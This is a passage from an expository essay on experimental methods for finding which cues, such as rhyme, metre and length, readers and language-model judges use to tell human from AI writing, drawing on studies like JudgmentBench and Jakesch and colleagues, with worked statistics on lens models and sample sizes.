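|---|---|---|
| Rhymes | Does not rhyme | 75% |
| Does not rhyme | Rhymes | 25% |
| Both rhyme, or neither does | | 50% |

A judge who goes by rhyme half the time and guesses the other half will score 25% on conflict pairs, because rhyme always gives the wrong answer and guesses are right half the time. On the reverse pairs, rhyme always gives the right answer, so the same judge will score 75%. If a test had equal numbers of both kinds and reported only overall accuracy, the judge would score 50% and seem to be guessing on every pair.

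The gap between 75% and 25% is 50 points, so the judge goes by rhyme 50% of the time. This method works even if the judge does better than guessing on the other judgements. If those are right 60% of the time, the two accuracies become 80% and 30%, and the gap is still 50 points.

Conflict pairs can mislead if the experimenter uses existing poems unaltered. Unrhymed human poems are often modern and difficult, so readers may choose a rhymed machine poem because they can understand it. The experimenter can largely avoid this problem by preparing rhymed and unrhymed versions of one machine poem and pairing each with the same human poem. Even then, the test cannot show whether judges treat rhyme as evidence of a human author or like the rhymed poem more.

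Averages can also hide judges who use the same cue in opposite ways. If half the judges take rhyme as a sign of a person and the other half take it as a sign of a chatbot, the group will score 50% on every kind of pair. The experimenter therefore needs enough pairs per judge to calculate each judge's gap.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test whether lawyers were judging by length. In the study, 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better text in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so they might have been responding to length.

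To find out, the team replaced the weaker text in some pairs with a new version that was longer than the better text. Twelve of the lawyers made 300 judgements of these altered pairs, each of which they had already judged in its original form. Their preference for the better text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The team separated the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q) by assuming that being longer helps a text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

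before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 points for Q. The lawyers originally preferred the better texts more often than the 50% expected by chance, and about two-thirds of that excess was therefore associated with length.

That share is uncertain, with a 95% interval for Q of 0.7 to 13.2 points. A longer legal analysis may also be more useful, in which case preferring it is not a mistake. The rewriting may have improved the weaker texts in other ways besides length. The team could have measured this by having the lawyers judge rewritten texts that were still shorter than the better ones.

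The effect was barely visible in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the better text 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% of the time when they were furthest apart, and the team found no significant relationship between the size of the gap and the choice. The lawyers may have responded to which text was longer rather than how much longer it was. Since the better text was nearly always the longer one, the team could detect this only by reversing the lengths.

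### Comparing the cues readers use with the cues that work

An experimenter who can't alter the texts can measure their features and fit two regressions. The first estimates how each feature changes the odds that readers will call a text human (cue use). The second estimates how the same features change the odds that a person wrote the text (cue validity).

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) used this method on personal profiles from a dating site, a freelancing site and Airbnb. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar profiles, then asked people whether each profile was human or machine-made. In the three main experiments, people were right only 50% to 52% of the time. But they agreed with each other slightly more than chance predicts (Fleiss' kappa = 0.07), so they probably shared some mistaken ideas.

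The researchers measured about 180 features, narrowed them to 15, and fitted both regressions to predict "AI" answers rather than "human" ones. They counted "not sure" as an "AI" answer. The table shows how some of the features changed the odds of an "AI" answer.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
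| Repetitive content | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Grammatical problems | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| Words about family | −9.0% | No significant change |
| Length | −9.6% | No significant change |

Readers were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, although they gave repetition too little weight. They misread grammatical problems, rare word pairs and contractions, and relied on family words and length, which did not help them. Their judgements were right 51.7% of the time. A rule that labelled a profile as AI if at least one in three separate raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time.

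A regression that predicts whether readers answered correctly, like those in the Czech and haiku studies, can miss a cue that strongly affects verdicts. A formula shows when this happens. Suppose that a share h of the rhymed poems in a test are human, and that a judge calls a share p of rhymed poems human, whoever wrote them. The judge's accuracy on rhymed poems is then:

hp + (1 − h)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)(p − 1/2)

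Accuracy is 50% if rhyme doesn't indicate whether a human wrote the poem (h is 1/2) or if the judge calls only half of the rhymed poems human (p is 1/2). A regression on correct answers therefore mixes cue use with cue validity, and shows no effect if either is absent. For example, readers called longer profiles human more often, but Jakesch and colleagues found that length had no effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.000).

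Psychologists combine the two regressions in what they call the lens model equation. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to language models that judge texts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

rₐ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the features predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the judge's answers. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, so it is high when the judge weighs the features in the way that best predicts the truth. The rest of the formula covers anything the features miss, and C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

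The equation helps explain why a judge does badly. Suppose that Rₑ is 0.56, Rₛ is 0.60 and C is zero. A judge who weighs the features correctly, with a G of 1, achieves a correlation of 0.34 with the truth. One who is just as consistent but has a G of 0.1 achieves only 0.03. Both had the same evidence, but the second relied on the wrong cues. In *Represented but misread*, for example, language models given further training treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail were almost unrelated to truth (a correlation of 0.03). They gave no weight to first-person pronouns, the most useful cue (−0.33).

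Regression shows only that a feature and a verdict are correlated, so the best check is to use the result to predict or change new verdicts. Jakesch and colleagues did both. Their regression predicted readers' answers with 57.6% accuracy on profiles that were not used to fit it. They then generated many new profiles and, as with filtering for rhyme, left the generator unchanged and kept only the fifth that their models predicted readers would be most likely to call human. New readers judged 65.7% of a sample of these profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles by real people.

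This is strong evidence that readers' verdicts follow predictable cues, but weaker evidence about any single cue, because the selection changed many features at once. Only the dating-profile experiment relied on the regression alone. The others used a language model trained on readers' verdicts, and the model may have picked up cues the researchers never measured.

The main difficulty with poems is that features tend to occur together, as rhyme and metre did in Porter and Machery's machine poems, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. A feature that hardly varies is also hard to test. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers tended to prefer whichever of two stories had shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.59 over 60 pairs. The pattern came mainly from 40 pairs written by GPT models. In the other 20 pairs, written by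 DeepSeek models, sentence length differed too little on average to show whether readers cared about it.

Pooling all readers in one regression can also hide differences between them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader with different priorities. One type, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to features such as readability, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary.

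Researchers can also use regression to compare generators after allowing for surface features. *RSI Arena* (2026) did this with 795 votes on pairs of AI answers. Adjusting for length and for formatting such as lists and bold text shrank the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models from 365 points to 208. A similar adjustment for rhyme would show how much of a verse generator's score depends on it, but would also remove credit that a poem deserves for rhyming well.

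### Controls that only a metre reader can pass

Workers could pass Lau and colleagues' control pairs without hearing any metre. To show that judges can hear metre, an experimenter needs items that judges can answer correctly only by hearing it.

In a suitable control, judges would see two versions of a line and choose the one with the more regular beat. The versions should have the same number of syllables, end in the same word, and make sense. The two lines about rough winds nearly qualify, but *do shake* sounds older than *shake*, so a judge might choose the metrical line because it sounds more like Shakespeare. The experimenter can prevent this by making the more modern-sounding line the metrical one in half of the controls.

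A test needs more than one or two controls, because a judge who guesses has an even chance of passing each. If judges must get eight out of ten right, about 5% of guessers will pass, as will 68% of judges who hear the difference well enough to answer correctly 80% of the time. If they must get 15 out of 20 right, 2% of guessers and 80% of those judges will pass.

Controls that test whether judges can hear metre should come after the verdicts on authorship, so that they don't alert judges to metre. The experimenter should keep the verdicts of people who fail, because dropping them would leave a group that is better at hearing metre than lay readers in general. If metre has no effect on the verdicts of people who pass, they probably can hear it but give it no weight. If metre affects only the verdicts of those who pass, some of the apparent neglect is an inability to hear it.

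A judge who hears the beat when asked about it may not notice it while deciding who wrote a poem, so passing a test of whether they can hear it does not prove that they use it in that decision.

### Why judges' own explanations are weak evidence

The simplest method is to ask judges for their reasons. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to explain one of their verdicts and sorted 800 of the replies. About 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Some reasons matched the regression results. People said that family details and words like *I* and *we* suggested a human author, and profiles with more of either did receive more "human" verdicts.

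Other reasons people gave were less informative. They cited errors as a sign of AI in 7% of replies and as a sign of a person in 5%. Those figures alone would not have shown that errors made readers slightly more likely to suspect AI overall. Length was one of the strongest cues in the regression, but it is not among the themes the researchers list.

People often don't know what influenced them, and give whatever reason seems plausible. Their reasons can also leave out a feature that the survey didn't ask about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey hadn't asked people how much they cared about it. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than others to the same question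 scored 5.6 points higher on average, allowing for the other features and for which model wrote it.

Participants also rated how much qualities such as helpfulness or creativity had influenced their choice. These ratings were closely related to how helpful or creative they found the answer, but hardly at all to the measured features. Similarly, a reader who says that a poem "flows" may accurately report an impression without knowing whether it came from the metre, the rhyme or the simple vocabulary.

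More concrete comments were a better guide. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length when rating answers in others. After judges give their verdicts, an experimenter should therefore ask them about specific features, such as whether the line endings or the beat seemed wrong. The replies can suggest which features to test, as they did for Jakesch and colleagues, but those features still need to be tested.

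### How many judgements it takes to show that metre doesn't matter

An experimenter can also use Lakens' method, which is designed to rule out differences large enough to matter, to calculate how many judgements are needed. Suppose accuracy is near 60% and the smallest difference that would matter is five percentage points.

The experimenter runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. The difference passes both if and only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. That interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

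Even if the two versions are truly equal, their observed accuracies will usually differ a little by chance. In 80% of experiments, the observed difference will be less than 1.28 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the experimenter must fit both distances inside the five points:

(1.645 + 1.28) × standard error = 0.05

The standard error therefore has to be about 0.0171. For two accuracies of 60%, each based on n independent judgements, it is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n), which equals 0.0171 when n is about 1,650 for each version. With 1,000 judgements per version, two equal versions would pass slightly less than half the time.

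Judgements of the same poem are not independent, so a real test needs more. The design effect is the number by which the experimenter must multiply the sample to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (judgements per poem − 1) × correlation within a poem

With 30 judgements per poem and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. The experimenter then needs about 4,000 judgements per version, spread over about 135 poems.

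| Judgements per poem | Design effect | Judgements per version | Poems per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 4,000 | 135 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,800 | 98 |

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and the figure of 4,000 is sensitive to it. Jakesch and colleagues' kappa of 0.07, a rough guide to the correlation for their profiles, would raise the figure to about 5,000. Porter and Machery's kappa of 0.005 would lower it to about 1,900. A small pilot study would give a better estimate of the correlation. The calculation also ignores any correlation between answers from the same judge.

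The figure of 1,650 independent judgements per version also depends on metre having no effect at all. If removing metre really changed accuracy by two points, which is still within the limit, the experimenter would need about 3,300.

Even so, such a test is affordable. Jakesch and colleagues paid their workers about $12.50 an hour, and each judgement took 23 seconds on average. At that rate, 4,000 judgements would cost roughly $320, not counting fees or the time spent on instructions.

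Finding enough poems may be harder than finding enough judges. With a correlation of 0.05, an experimenter needs at least 83 poems per version, however many people judge each one. The 50 quatrains that Lau and colleagues generated for their full system would have been too few.
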